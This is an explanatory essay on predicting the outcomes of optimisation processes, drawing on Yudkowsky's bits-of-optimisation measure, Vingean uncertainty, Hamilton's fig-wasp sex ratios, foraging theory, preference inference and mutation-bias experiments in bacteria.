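# Predicting what an optimisation process will produce

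## What an optimisation process is, and what predicting one means

An optimisation process is any process that is more likely than chance to end on options that rank high by some standard. Natural selection is an example, because over many generations it leaves a population full of variants that reproduce well. Other examples are a navigation program that finds a quick way across town and an engineer designing a bridge. These have almost nothing physically in common, but they all count as optimisation processes because each has an enormous number of possible outcomes, most of them useless, and ends on one of the few that score well.

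Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, described optimisation as hitting small targets in a large search space. His example in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) is a car. Car parts put together at random will almost certainly not carry anyone anywhere, so a process that reliably produces working cars does something that chance does not. Yudkowsky counted both human intelligence and natural selection as optimisation processes. He called the description an approximation, since neither people nor evolution have fully consistent preferences.

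Someone who knows that a process optimises will often want to predict its outcome, but can rarely watch the search. A biologist cannot follow every mutation in a wild population, and few drivers have read the code of their navigation program. The problem is how much an observer can say about the outcome without watching the search, and what they would need to know to say it.

### The parts of the process

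Any such process has four parts. The *option space* is the set of candidates the process could in principle produce. The *generator* proposes candidates. The *ranking* is the order, from worst to best, that the process in effect imposes on the options. *Selection* is whatever makes higher-ranked candidates more likely to become the result.

| | Natural selection | Route planner | Neural network in training |
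|---|---|---|---|
| Option space | Every possible genome | Every route between two addresses | Every setting of the network's weights |
| Generator | Mutation and recombination | The rule that extends partial routes, road by road | The starting weights and the rule for the next small change |
| Ranking | How many copies a variant leaves, compared with its rivals | Travel time | Error on the training examples |
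| Selection | Better reproducers make up more of the next generation | The program drops slow routes and keeps the fastest | Each correction moves the weights towards lower error |

In natural selection, offspring inherit their parents' DNA with a few random copying errors, and sexual species also shuffle the genes of two parents together. Most of the errors have no effect or are harmful. Variants whose carriers leave more offspring take up a larger share of the next generation, and the process repeats. Yudkowsky calls this the "non-chance retention of chance mutations" in *Optimization* (2008), which distinguishes the random source of variants from the non-random selection among them.

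A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, is a less clear-cut case. To train one, engineers run it on examples, measure its error, calculate which slight change to each weight would reduce that error, make the changes, and repeat the process many thousands of times. Natural selection produces many variants and loses most of them, whereas this method, called gradient descent, calculates one next step from the slope of the error and takes it, so generation and selection happen almost in the same step. The generator still matters, because the weights that training can reach depend on their starting values and on the size of each step. In some kinds of training, the network's existing behaviour also acts as a generator. The network produces several answers, a score ranks them, and the corrections make answers like the high-scoring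 ones more frequent.

Yudkowsky pointed out in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008) that a ranking belongs to the process rather than to the options. A slow coast road ranks low for a program that minimises travel time and high for a couple on holiday, and no fact about the road makes either ranking correct. The ranking doesn't have to exist as a list anywhere. Biologists infer natural selection's ranking from which variants displace which. Occasionally no ranking exists, as when variant A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky declined to count a population going round such a loop as optimising.

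A generator produces some candidates more often than others. *Supply* is how often each candidate comes up before selection acts, and *selection pressure* is how strongly the process then favours higher-ranked candidates over lower-ranked ones. Salamon and Rayhawk (2009), in *Selective processes bring tag-alongs*, illustrate the difference with someone who takes the first ten objects out of a bucket and keeps the one with the most polka dots. If the spotted objects in the bucket also tend to be red, the winner will probably be red, although nobody was selecting for red. With different objects in the bucket, the winner under the same criterion might be blue. Keeping any one of the five most spotted of the ten would put weaker selection pressure on the same supply.

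### Bits of optimisation

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, gave a way to put a number on how much a process has achieved. Count the options that rank at least as high as the result, and divide by the number of all options. The bits of optimisation are minus the base-two logarithm of that fraction:

bits = −log₂ (options ranking at least as high as the result ÷ all options)

Suppose a delivery van passes ten junctions between its depot and a shop, and at each one the driver can take either of two roads. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, routes, and we assume no two take the same time. If a planner returns the fastest, the fraction of routes that rank at least as high is 1/1,024, so the result scores 10 bits. The second fastest scores 9 bits, the 512th fastest 1 bit and the slowest 0. Each additional bit halves the number of routes that are as good or better. A one-in-a-million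 result scores about 20 bits.

An observer can also use the scale in reverse, to predict an outcome from the power of the process. Anyone who knows the ranking, and expects the planner to achieve at least 8 bits of optimisation, can predict that the van will take one of the four fastest routes. When the observer knows neither the ranking nor the power of the process, Yudkowsky advised using some of the evidence to infer each, then checking whether the two together predict the rest. Assuming that an optimiser is at work must improve the predictions enough to outweigh the complexity it adds.

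A high count of bits does not by itself show that an optimiser was present. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that if every optimiser we might expect to meet would reach 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

A deeper difficulty is what "chance" means. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) asks what exactly a million random tries would be. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, answers with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if nobody acted or if somebody took a standard action. Counting each of the van's routes once amounts to assuming a driver who tosses a coin at every junction. If half of all drivers would find the fastest route just by following the road signs, a planner that returns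 it scores only 1 bit, not 10. One commenter on the review thought that choosing the right default was more or less the entire problem. It is hard to disagree, because although the choice is easy for ten junctions, there is no agreed default for "all possible organisms".

The measure also deliberately ignores how far apart the options are and how much effort the search takes. It uses only the order of the options, so the second-best route scores one bit less than the best, whether it is a second slower or an hour slower. A program that laboriously checks every option gets the top score, as readers of Yudkowsky's posts complained at the time. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggested dividing the power by the resources used to measure intelligence. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define a related measure that does count effort. Their search efficiency is the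 base-ten logarithm of the effort a random walk takes to reach the goal divided by the effort the organism's own route takes. They applied it to models of amoeba-like cells moving along a chemical trail and of flatworms regrowing their heads after exposure to barium, and estimated that the organisms were from two hundred to a sextillion times as efficient as random search, or roughly 2.3 to 21 on their scale.

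### When the ranking does not settle the result

An observer who knows the option space and the ranking can sometimes predict the result from those alone. Suppose one of the van's 1,024 routes takes 20 minutes and all the others take longer, and two planners each check every route. One planner starts with the route that turns left at every junction, and the other with the route that turns right at every junction. Both return the same route. *Search order*, the sequence in which a process generates or examines its candidates, makes no difference here, and the observer can name the result without knowing anything about either program.

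Now suppose four of the 1,024 routes tie for fastest at 20 minutes, and each planner keeps the first of these it finds. The two planners may well return different routes. Singling out one route from 1,024 takes 10 bits of information. The ranking supplies 8 bits by narrowing the candidates to four, and the other 2 have to come from knowing the search order.

The route is much harder to predict if the planners stop searching early. If they stop at the first route under 25 minutes, and 64 routes qualify, the ranking and the stopping rule together supply only 4 of the 10 bits needed to identify the route. If each planner instead examines a hundred routes drawn at random and returns the fastest of those, the sample has only about a one in ten chance of including the fastest route of all. On average the planner returns about the tenth fastest route, and two such planners agree on a route only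 about one time in twenty. An observer who predicted the fastest route would usually name the wrong one, though their prediction of a fast journey would usually be accurate.

Most interesting searches stop early in this sense, because they have too many options to check. A hundred junctions instead of ten would give more than 10³⁰ routes. Route planners don't need to check every route, because travel times add up along a road, which lets a program rule out whole groups of routes at once. Evolution has no such shortcut, and people working on hard problems seldom have one.

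### Result, steps and method

Predicting the *result* of a process means saying which option it will end on, or which group of options the result will belong to. Predicting its *steps* means saying which candidates it will go through on the way. Predicting its *internal method* means saying how it generates and compares candidates. An observer can predict any one of these without being able to predict the others. For example, someone may know that the van will take the 20-minute route without knowing whether the program checked the ring road first, or whether it checks routes one at a time or in batches. The programmer may know the method in full and still have to run the program to find out which route it picks.

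Yudkowsky was most interested in cases where one can predict the result but not the steps. *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives the examples of a chess champion's games and a friend's drive to the airport. A reader responding to the post thought such cases were quite ordinary and gave the example of a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, anyone can predict the temperature of the room for weeks ahead, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. Billiards is the usual contrast, because predicting where the balls will come to rest after a shot normally requires working through every collision.

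Another reader objected that a pinball also reaches the hole at the bottom by an unpredictable path, and that this does not show gravity is intelligent. One reply was that the odds of each bounce are enough to predict where the ball ends, whereas the odds of each chess move are not enough to predict who wins. That looks wrong, since complete odds for every move in every position would also determine the odds of winning. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives a better answer, which is that describing something as optimisation is useful only where no simpler description predicts as well. We can predict that a coin that always lands heads will do so again without saying it wants to, and we can predict where the pinball ends from gravity and the slope of the table.

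Usage varies, and the research group Dovetail notes on its wiki that the terminology "has not yet settled down". Dovetail counts any system whose state moves up a given ordering as an optimising system, which includes a ball rolling into a valley.

### Three ways to predict one

The question took its present form in Yudkowsky's 2008 blog posts. *Optimization and the Singularity*, published on 23 June and later reworked as *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, treated natural selection and human intelligence as two examples of optimisation processes. *Optimization* followed on 13 September with an early version of the bits measure, and the posts on prediction came out in late October. *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, from the same year, connected these ideas to an old dispute in evolutionary biology about whether predators would evolve to limit their breeding for the good of the group.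 Some biologists had wrongly predicted that they would, and Yudkowsky thought people could make the same kind of mistake about artificial minds.

There are three main views of how an observer should predict what an optimisation process will produce. The first is that the observer should work out what the process selects for and expect a result that ranks high by that standard. The second is that they should study the generator and expect one of the candidates it produces most often. The third, *projection*, is that they should ask what they would choose themselves and expect the process to arrive at the same thing.

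## Predicting the result from what the process selects for

The first view is attractive because it requires so little information. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves, and he would guess the same next move for either player, whichever looked best to him. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is therefore a prediction that the game will end in one of the positions where Kasparov has won. There are a vast number of these, but the prediction still rules out enough other positions that the game can prove him wrong. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on a win.

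His other example is a visitor to a strange city whose friend is driving them to the airport. The visitor has no idea whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, but is confident of arriving, and would be just as confident if the friend lived in another district and made entirely different turns. Yudkowsky contrasted this with a coin that someone turns over once a minute. Anyone can work out which face it will show after a hundred minutes without imagining each turn, but the same method also gives the face at every minute in between. The visitor can predict only the end of the journey, and can do so without knowing where it starts.

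The visitor does need to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. The friend's wish determines how the possible outcomes are ranked, and the friend's planning and local knowledge determine how high the result will rank. A mistake about the ranking is more serious than a mistake about the friend's abilities, because a skilful driver who secretly wanted the visitor to miss the flight would make sure they did. The same applies to a machine whose designer wanted one thing but trained it on a measure of something slightly different.

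The American philosopher Daniel Dennett had already given this method of prediction a name, the *intentional stance*, and used a chess computer to compare it with two others. An observer who takes the physical stance works out the computer's next move from its circuits and voltages, which is hopeless in practice, and one who takes the design stance works it out from the program. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the computer as a rational player that wants to win and expects it to do what such a player ought to do. Dennett thought this legitimate wherever it predicts well, whatever the player is made of. The observer can use it to predict moves as well as results, but can predict moves only as far as they can find the good ones.

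### Predicting a stronger player

Nobody who plays chess worse than Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, can predict all its moves unaided. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article in an online encyclopedia, gives the argument. If a club player could predict every move Deep Blue would make, the player could make the same moves and would therefore play at least as well as Deep Blue. This limit is named after Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer. The programmers can find out the moves by running the program, but then the predictions come from the computer.

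The argument concerns the whole sequence of moves. Even a beginner can predict that Deep Blue will recapture a queen or play a forced move. The argument also doesn't rule out predicting the result. *Vingean uncertainty* points out that Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win. As observers rate a player's skill more highly, they become less sure of the next move but more sure of the outcome.

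*What is Vingean uncertainty?* compares a very strong opponent with one who picks at random among moves that look reasonable to you. You are equally unsure what either will play next, but you should expect to lose to the strong one. The game against the random player is open, because nothing makes their moves turn out better than they look. Your confidence about the result therefore comes from knowing what kind of process chooses the moves, even though the moves may look much the same.

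However, an unpredictable process is not necessarily a strong one. As Arbital notes, a process may surprise people because it searches a part of the option space that they handle badly, and still be the weaker player overall. Knowing what one side is trying to achieve is also not enough to predict the result when the other side is trying to achieve the opposite. In 1997 everyone knew that Kasparov wanted to win, but they needed to know whether Deep Blue had become stronger than him.

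### Coin tosses and balls in valleys

In *Seq rerun belief in intelligence*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a reader objected that getting predictable results from unpredictable steps doesn't seem to be unique to optimisation, because a fair coin does the same. We can predict that a long series of tosses will come out close to half heads without being able to predict any single toss.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives a test that separates the two cases. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, even when disturbed on the way. One example is a short program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it continues from the new number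 and still reaches 1.41421356. Similarly, if a prankster removes a wall from a building site overnight, the builders put up another the next day. By contrast, moving one billiard ball a few inches while the others are in motion will probably change where they all come to rest, and a nudged satellite does not tend to return to its old orbit.

Coin tosses fail the test because later tosses don't compensate for earlier ones. If a cheat makes the first 40 of 100 tosses come up heads, the other 60 still average 30 heads, so the expected total is 70. In a series of 10,000 tosses, the share of heads would still be close to half, at about 50.2%, but only because the later tosses far outnumber the first 40. Heads would still lead tails by 40 on average. A driver who meets a closed road, by contrast, changes the remaining turns to make up for it.

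Flint accepts that his definition counts a ball rolling into a valley as an optimising system. He treats optimisation as a matter of degree and measures it by the range of disturbances a system can overcome. Gravity will bring the ball back if someone pushes it partway up the slope, but it will not get the ball past a fence. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. The robot also has what Flint calls retargetability, because a tiny change to its memory would give it a different destination, while no tiny change to the ball would do the same.

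This answers the coin objection well. It handles the ball less well, but the ball, like the pinball, is predictable from the slope alone. Flint's test is useful in practice because it indicates which details an observer can ignore. Someone who has watched a driver get round several closed roads can reasonably stop worrying about the next one, but should still worry about an empty fuel tank, because every such system has limits beyond which it no longer recovers.

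### Optimality models and Hamilton's sex ratios

Biologists have also tested the method on natural selection, which, unlike a chess player or a driver, has no mind. They use *optimality models*, in which the modeller lists the strategies open to an animal, chooses a measure of success such as energy gained per minute, and calculates which strategy scores highest. If the best strategy depends on what other animals do, the modeller looks for an evolutionarily stable strategy, which no rare alternative can beat once the whole population follows it.

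Optimality models usually leave out genes. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, explain that modellers expect selection to overcome any genetic or developmental obstacle when a trait matters enough to reproduction. This approach predicts the result purely from what selection favours, so it assumes that the necessary variants will arise, although mutation produces some variants far more often than others.

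The most famous of these predictions concerns the proportion of sons. In a large population that mates at random, selection favours equal investment in sons and daughters, because members of the rarer sex have more offspring on average. In 1967 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton considered species in which a few mothers lay their eggs in one place, the young mate there, and the daughters then leave. Brothers compete for mates, so a mother gains little from having many sons. *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship* gives the predicted fraction of a mother's investment that goes to sons as (n − 1)/2n, where n is the number of unrelated mothers in the patch. The fraction is 0.25 with two mothers and 0.45 with ten. With one mother it is zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise the daughters.

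The formula follows from counting how a mother's genes reach the next generation. Suppose each mother lays k eggs, one of them makes a fraction x of hers sons, and the average fraction in the patch is z. *Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution* gives the two routes. Provided every female finds a mate, the mother has k(1 − x) daughters. Her sons are a share x/nz of all the males, and there are nk(1 − z) females for the males to mate with. Adding the two gives:

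success = k[(1 − x) + x(1 − z)/z]

If every mother makes the same fraction r of her eggs sons, turning one more egg into a son has three effects. The mother loses one daughter. She gains the (1 − r)/r mates that an average son obtains. Her other sons lose 1/nr mates between them, because the patch now has one more male and one fewer female. The fraction is stable when these cancel out:

−1 + (1 − r)/r − 1/nr = 0, which gives r = (n − 1)/2n

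Suppose two mothers lay 100 eggs each, and the second lays 25 sons. If the first also lays 25, she has 75 daughters and her sons fertilise 75 females, which add up to a score of 150. If she lays 50 sons, her score falls to about 133, and if she lays 10, it falls to about 137. She does best with 25 sons, and so does the second mother, so neither can gain by changing.

An observer can do this calculation without knowing anything about how a wasp decides what to lay. The prediction concerns only the result and is a number that someone can check.

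### What the wasps do

Fig wasps are among the best animals for testing this prediction. A mated female enters a fig through a tiny opening and lays her eggs in the flowers. Her sons mate within the fig and chew an exit hole, and the daughters fly off to find other figs. In many species the mothers die inside, so researchers can count them. Sons come from unfertilised eggs and daughters from fertilised ones, which gives the mother a way to control the proportion of each.

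Hamilton's formula must be corrected for this system of inheritance. Inbreeding makes a wasp mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons, so selection favours even fewer sons. In a species where two mothers typically share a fig, the predicted fraction of sons in a two-mother fig drops from 0.25 to 3/14, or about 0.21.

Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, reviewed 36 data sets on 25 species. Broods contained more daughters than sons when few mothers shared a fig, and the proportion of sons rose as mothers were added. The proportion fell in only two of the 33 data sets covering two-mother figs and one of the 25 covering three-mother figs. Lone mothers averaged 12% sons across 39 species. That is about as low as could be expected, since a lone mother needs enough sons to mate with all her daughters and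 to cut the exit hole.

The exact numbers fit less well, because the proportion of sons rises less than the corrected formula predicts as mothers are added. Hamilton had noticed the same shortfall in his own figs and concluded that "either the facts are misleading or the theory needs to be modified". In a later review of 23 species, Hamilton's own data fitted his predictions worst. The biologist Steven Orzack raised a different problem. Most studies report the average for a whole fig, but the formula applies to individual mothers, and the average can match it even when one mother lays too many sons and another too few.

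Greeff and Kjellberg also calculated how much a wasp benefits from adjusting her number of sons. In a population where everyone lays equal numbers of sons and daughters, a mother alone in a fig who lays only 10% sons does 80% better than the others. Fine adjustment helps far less. For a mother of 210 offspring who shares a fig with one other mother, the best number of sons is 45, but anything from 42 to 48 gives at least 99.9% of the maximum. The best number also shifts if the other mother lays a few more or fewer eggs. It seems, then, that an observer can rely on the ranking when options differ greatly in score, but should expect results to vary among options that score almost the same.

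The order in which wasps lay sons and daughters may partly explain why the prediction fits. Researchers who killed mothers partway through laying found that they lay mostly sons first and mostly daughters afterwards. Mothers who share a fig interfere with one another and lay fewer eggs each, so they stop earlier in the sequence, and the proportion of sons rises even if no wasp responds to the number of rivals. In two species, however, mothers laid more sons when they had companions, even though the experimenters had prevented those companions from producing young. Hamilton didn't need these details to calculate his prediction, but they are probably needed to explain its remaining errors.

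The pattern extends well beyond figs. *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae, suits the theory for similar reasons. According to *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis*, the flightless males compete for mates where they hatch, while the females mate, usually once, and leave. *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis* (2020) says researchers have found that organisms as different as malaria parasites and fig wasps adjust their sex ratios in this way. *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition* (2023) discusses exceptions, in which groups produce very few sons even when many mothers lay together, although the formula predicts that nearly half the offspring will be male.

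### What animals eat

Optimal diet theory applies the same method to food. Suppose a bird gets 60 calories from a large worm, which takes 10 seconds to eat, and 10 calories from a small one, which takes 5 seconds. Eating a small worm brings in 2 calories a second. If the bird finds a large worm after every 10 seconds of searching, eating only large worms brings in 60 calories every 20 seconds, or 3 a second, so the bird should ignore the small ones. If large worms take 50 seconds to find, eating only large worms brings in 1 calorie a second, so the bird should eat both kinds. The number of small worms doesn't affect whether they are worth eating.

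Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, tested this with mealworms on a conveyor belt. They varied how often the worms came past and presented the two types in random order, so the birds could not tell which was next. The birds took the more profitable type in 95% of cases, as the theory predicts. In 77% of cases, though, they attacked the less profitable type at a rate statistically indistinguishable from always attacking it, which the theory predicts only when the more profitable type is scarce.

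A 2001 review by Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen found that the theory could explain at least the basic diet choices of many predators, but perhaps not of those that hunt moving prey. One likely reason is that a hunter's diet then depends on which animals escape as well as on which it prefers. The prey are also under selection, in the opposite direction.

A related model predicts that an animal will leave a dwindling patch of food when its rate of gain there drops to the average for the whole area, including travelling time. Nonacs (2001) found that animals deviated from the calculated optimum in 23 of 26 quantitative studies, mostly by staying too long. Part of the reason is that payoffs are hard for both the biologist and the animal to measure, but random measurement error should make animals leave too early about as often as too late. That the errors mostly go one way suggests that the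 model leaves something out, such as the danger of travelling or the value of learning more about the patch.

### Adaptive stories

Adding a missing factor can rescue almost any failed prediction. The American biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this complaint in a well-known 1979 paper, accusing their colleagues of dividing an organism into separate traits, inventing a purpose for each, and replacing the purpose with another whenever it failed. They argued that some traits have no purpose of their own and exist only as by-products of others. According to a UC Santa Cruz course page, their portrait of the field was a caricature, but it forced biologists to examine their methods.

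Hamilton's formula largely escapes the charge because it produces a number before anyone opens the fig. Nonacs and Dill defended foraging theory in a similar way, arguing that it generates competing hypotheses that experiments can tell apart. They were answering a proposal that animals *satisfice*, or settle for whatever is good enough, which they said makes no testable predictions. That seems too strong, because a satisficer is testable if its threshold is fixed in advance, as with a route planner that takes the first route under 25 minutes. The problem arises only if the biologist infers the threshold from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

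The same standard applies to the wasps that produce fewer sons than Hamilton's theory predicts. Iritani, West and Abe (2021) showed mathematically in *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios* that cooperation between related females can favour this stronger bias towards daughters. The explanation is reasonable, but so far it is the kind of repair to a theory that Gould and Lewontin distrusted. Biologists could test it properly by first measuring kinship and cooperation, and then predicting which species have the extra bias.

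### One behaviour, many goals

Hamilton could start from the ranking because biologists can count offspring. With people, an observer usually has to infer the goal from behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone is not enough to identify it. They split an agent into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

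Four different explanations fit Kasparov's moves equally well, and watching more games couldn't show which is right. He may want to win and plan brilliantly. He may want nothing and have a planner that produces those moves regardless. He may want, in each position, to make exactly the move he makes. Or he may want to lose and have a planner that always works against his wishes.

Armstrong and Mindermann give good grounds for thinking that preferring the simplest explanation will not pick out the sensible pair of planner and reward. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any correct pair must reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than one that describes the behaviour itself. Describing the man who wants nothing, or the man who wants each move for its own sake, takes almost nothing more than that, so these pairs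 are among the simplest. Reversing both the goal and the planner of the sensible pair also makes its description only slightly longer. The argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

This is a weaker objection to the first view than it may appear. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and all the rival pairs imply that same behaviour. Someone who expects Kasparov to win will therefore be right whichever pair is correct.

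The pairs predict different behaviour when the planner changes and the goal stays the same. With a flawless planner, the Kasparov who wants to win would win more often, and the one who secretly wants to lose would start losing on purpose. The ambiguity also matters to anyone who wants to help the person. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any choice a helper makes, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and would make that choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

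Their remedy is to add assumptions about the goal or the planner that cannot come from observation. People evidently do this already, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. When a tournament chess player leaves his queen undefended, nearly everyone concludes that he made a mistake rather than that he wanted to lose it.

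## Predicting the result from which variants arise

Hamilton could predict a wasp's brood from the ranking alone partly because a mother wasp can lay almost any mixture of sons and daughters. Other organisms have fewer options. Bacteria exposed to a new antibiotic may have to wait for a mutation that makes one of them resistant, and some resistance mutations arise far more often than others. Optimality models leave out these differences in frequency, which are the starting point for an observer who studies the generator.

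Evolution is a good test of this approach because biologists can measure how often a mutation arises separately from how much it helps. In bacteria, they can even change a mutation's rate without changing its benefit.

### Variation multiplied by selection

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the change in a population's average traits as

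change = (variation × selection) + bias + noise

The formula comes from the Price equation, an identity in evolutionary biology that splits any change in an average into two parts. One part arises because some types become more common, and the other because the types themselves change. The first part equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is a type's growth compared with the average. This covariance is the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of the line that best predicts fitness from the trait. The slope measures selection, and because it is multiplied by the variance, even strong selection has little effect where individuals hardly differ. The bias term covers direct changes to the trait, such as mutations that tend to make offspring smaller than their parents, and the noise term covers chance.

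Suppose wing length in a population of birds has a variance of 1 and beak depth has a variance of 0.01. Selection favours longer wings with a slope of 1 and deeper beaks with a slope of 2. If the traits vary independently, average wing length changes by 1 × 1 = 1, while average beak depth changes by only 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, even though selection on it is stronger.

When traits vary together, as they often do, the covariance between them also matters. Suppose long-winged birds tend to have shallow beaks, with a covariance of −0.05. Selection on beaks contributes 0.02 to the change in average beak depth, but selection on wings contributes −0.05 × 1, so the average beak gets shallower by 0.03 even though selection favours deeper ones. Anyone who predicted from the ranking of beaks alone would get the direction wrong.

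This is weaker evidence for the importance of supply than it may seem. Frank describes the law as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis. It is true of every population by definition, so it can't show how often a lack of variation limits selection. It also covers only the variants a population already has, so a mutation that no bird carries adds nothing to the variance, however useful it would be.

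### The argument that mutation is too weak

For much of the twentieth century, most evolutionary biologists thought that mutation could not determine the direction of adaptation. The argument goes back to the British geneticists R. A. Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, who compared mutation and selection as opposing pressures on a population.

Suppose a mutation arises in one of every 100,000 births and lowers its carriers' reproduction by 1%. Each generation, mutation adds 0.00001 to the share of the population that carries it, and selection removes 1% of the carriers. The two balance when one individual in a thousand is a carrier, because 1% of 0.001 is 0.00001. Mutation can therefore keep producing this variant forever without making it common. Haldane concluded that mutation could direct evolution only if its rate were unusually high or if the outcome did not affect reproduction.

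The arithmetic is correct, but Yampolsky and Stoltzfus (2001), in *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution*, argued that it applies only when all the relevant variants are already present. Mutation then changes their frequencies only slightly, and selection easily outweighs it. When the useful variants are not yet present, mutation also determines which of them become available for selection to act on. They used a simple population model to show that a bias in introducing variants can strongly influence the course of evolution even when mutation rates are tiny compared with the variants' selective advantages.

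The older view followed partly from a definition. Stoltzfus (2018) points out in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause* that the founders of modern evolutionary theory defined evolution as a shift in the frequencies of available variants. Under that definition, the appearance of a new variant isn't an evolutionary cause.

An analogy on the biology blog Sandwalk (2019) illustrates the difference. A blind robot climbs a rugged mountain by reaching out with a limb to propose a step, then accepting or rejecting it. If it accepts only upward steps but reaches left more often than right, it will tend to end up on peaks to the left of where it started. The bias has this effect without pushing the robot downhill, so it does not matter that it is too weak to do so.

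### When useful mutations are rare

The size of the effect is easiest to calculate in a population where useful mutations arise so seldom that each one either dies out or takes over before the next appears. Biologists call the takeover *fixation*. If N is the population size, μ the rate at which a mutation arises and π the chance that a new copy reaches fixation, successful mutations of that kind occur at a rate of Nμπ. Dividing the rate for one mutation by the rate for another cancels the population size:

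odds of A over B = (μ of A ÷ μ of B) × (π of A ÷ π of B)

Even a helpful mutation usually disappears by chance while only a few individuals carry it. In the standard model, the chance that it survives and spreads is about twice its advantage, if that advantage is small. The odds that mutation A spreads rather than mutation B are therefore roughly A's mutation rate times its advantage, divided by the same product for B.

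The table applies this to a population of 100,000 bacteria in which A arises ten times as often as B but helps less. A and B are alternatives, so a cell can't benefit from both.

| | Mutation A | Mutation B |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 2% | 5% |
| New copies arise | Once in 100 generations | Once in 1,000 generations |
| Chance that a new copy spreads | About 4% | About 10% |
| A successful copy arises | Once in 2,500 generations | Once in 10,000 generations |

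A wins four times out of five. An observer who knew only the ranking would predict B and would usually be wrong. B would need an advantage of about 20% for the odds to be even.

*Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which these conditions held. Researchers exposed cultures of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* to the antibiotic rifampicin and found 35 different resistance mutations in one gene. They measured the advantage of all 35 and the mutation rate of 11. The advantages were large, from 30% to 90%, so the chance of spreading varied only from 0.45 to 0.83, whereas the mutation rates varied thirtyfold. The ratio therefore predicts that mutation should matter much more than selection in determining which kind of resistance appears, and it did. Mutations appeared in the cultures roughly in proportion to their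 mutation rates, and the two most frequent had only middling fitness.

In another experiment, twenty populations of a virus that infects bacteria each adapted through a single mutation. The most common mutation appeared in six populations but was only the fourth fittest. A model that included both the measured fitness advantages and typical mutation rates predicted the outcomes better than one that assumed all mutations arose equally often. When other researchers repeated the procedure with three more viruses, the most common mutation was not the fittest in any of them.

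### Changing the supply

Those results are correlations, so something other than mutation rate could explain them. The most convincing evidence comes from experiments that change the generator but leave selection unchanged.

One of these, which Cano and colleagues cite as proof of cause and effect, exposed 192 lines of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* to rising doses of the antibiotic cefotaxime. Some lines came from a normal strain and others from two strains with defective DNA repair, each of which produces an excess of a different type of mutation. In the gene where most of the resistance mutations occurred, each defective strain tended to become resistant through the type it produced most, even though all the lines faced the same drug.

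The defective strains also mutate faster overall, which makes them somewhat unusual. A second experiment avoided this problem with two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that had lost the ability to move. One adapted through the same single-letter change in a gene called *ntrB* more than 95% of the time, while the other adapted through changes in various genes. The researchers traced this difference to a few letters of nearby DNA that make the *ntrB* mutation unusually frequent but do not alter the protein. The first strain stopped relying on the mutation when they removed this hotspot, and the second began relying on it when they added the hotspot.

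A mutational hotspot makes evolution easier to predict but does not necessarily improve the result. *Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments* reports that a hotspot can quickly produce a useful mutation and keep populations from reaching fitter alternatives that arise more slowly. Whether the quick mutation is worse than the alternatives depends on the environment.

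More recent work suggests a limit to predicting from the supply of mutations. In *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025) tested whether a population gradually uses up the helpful mutations of the type it produces most. They engineered *E. coli* strains that either exaggerated or reversed the species' natural bias. According to *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, strains that mainly produced the normally rare types reached a wider range of helpful mutations, while strains with an exaggerated natural bias had as little as a tenth of the usual number. Whether the most common mutations will supply the next improvement may therefore depend on how long the population has already been adapting under the same bias.

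### Large populations

The 4-to-1 odds depend on A having time to take over before a successful B arrives. In the population of 100,000, A needs about a thousand generations to spread, and a successful B appears only once every 10,000 generations.

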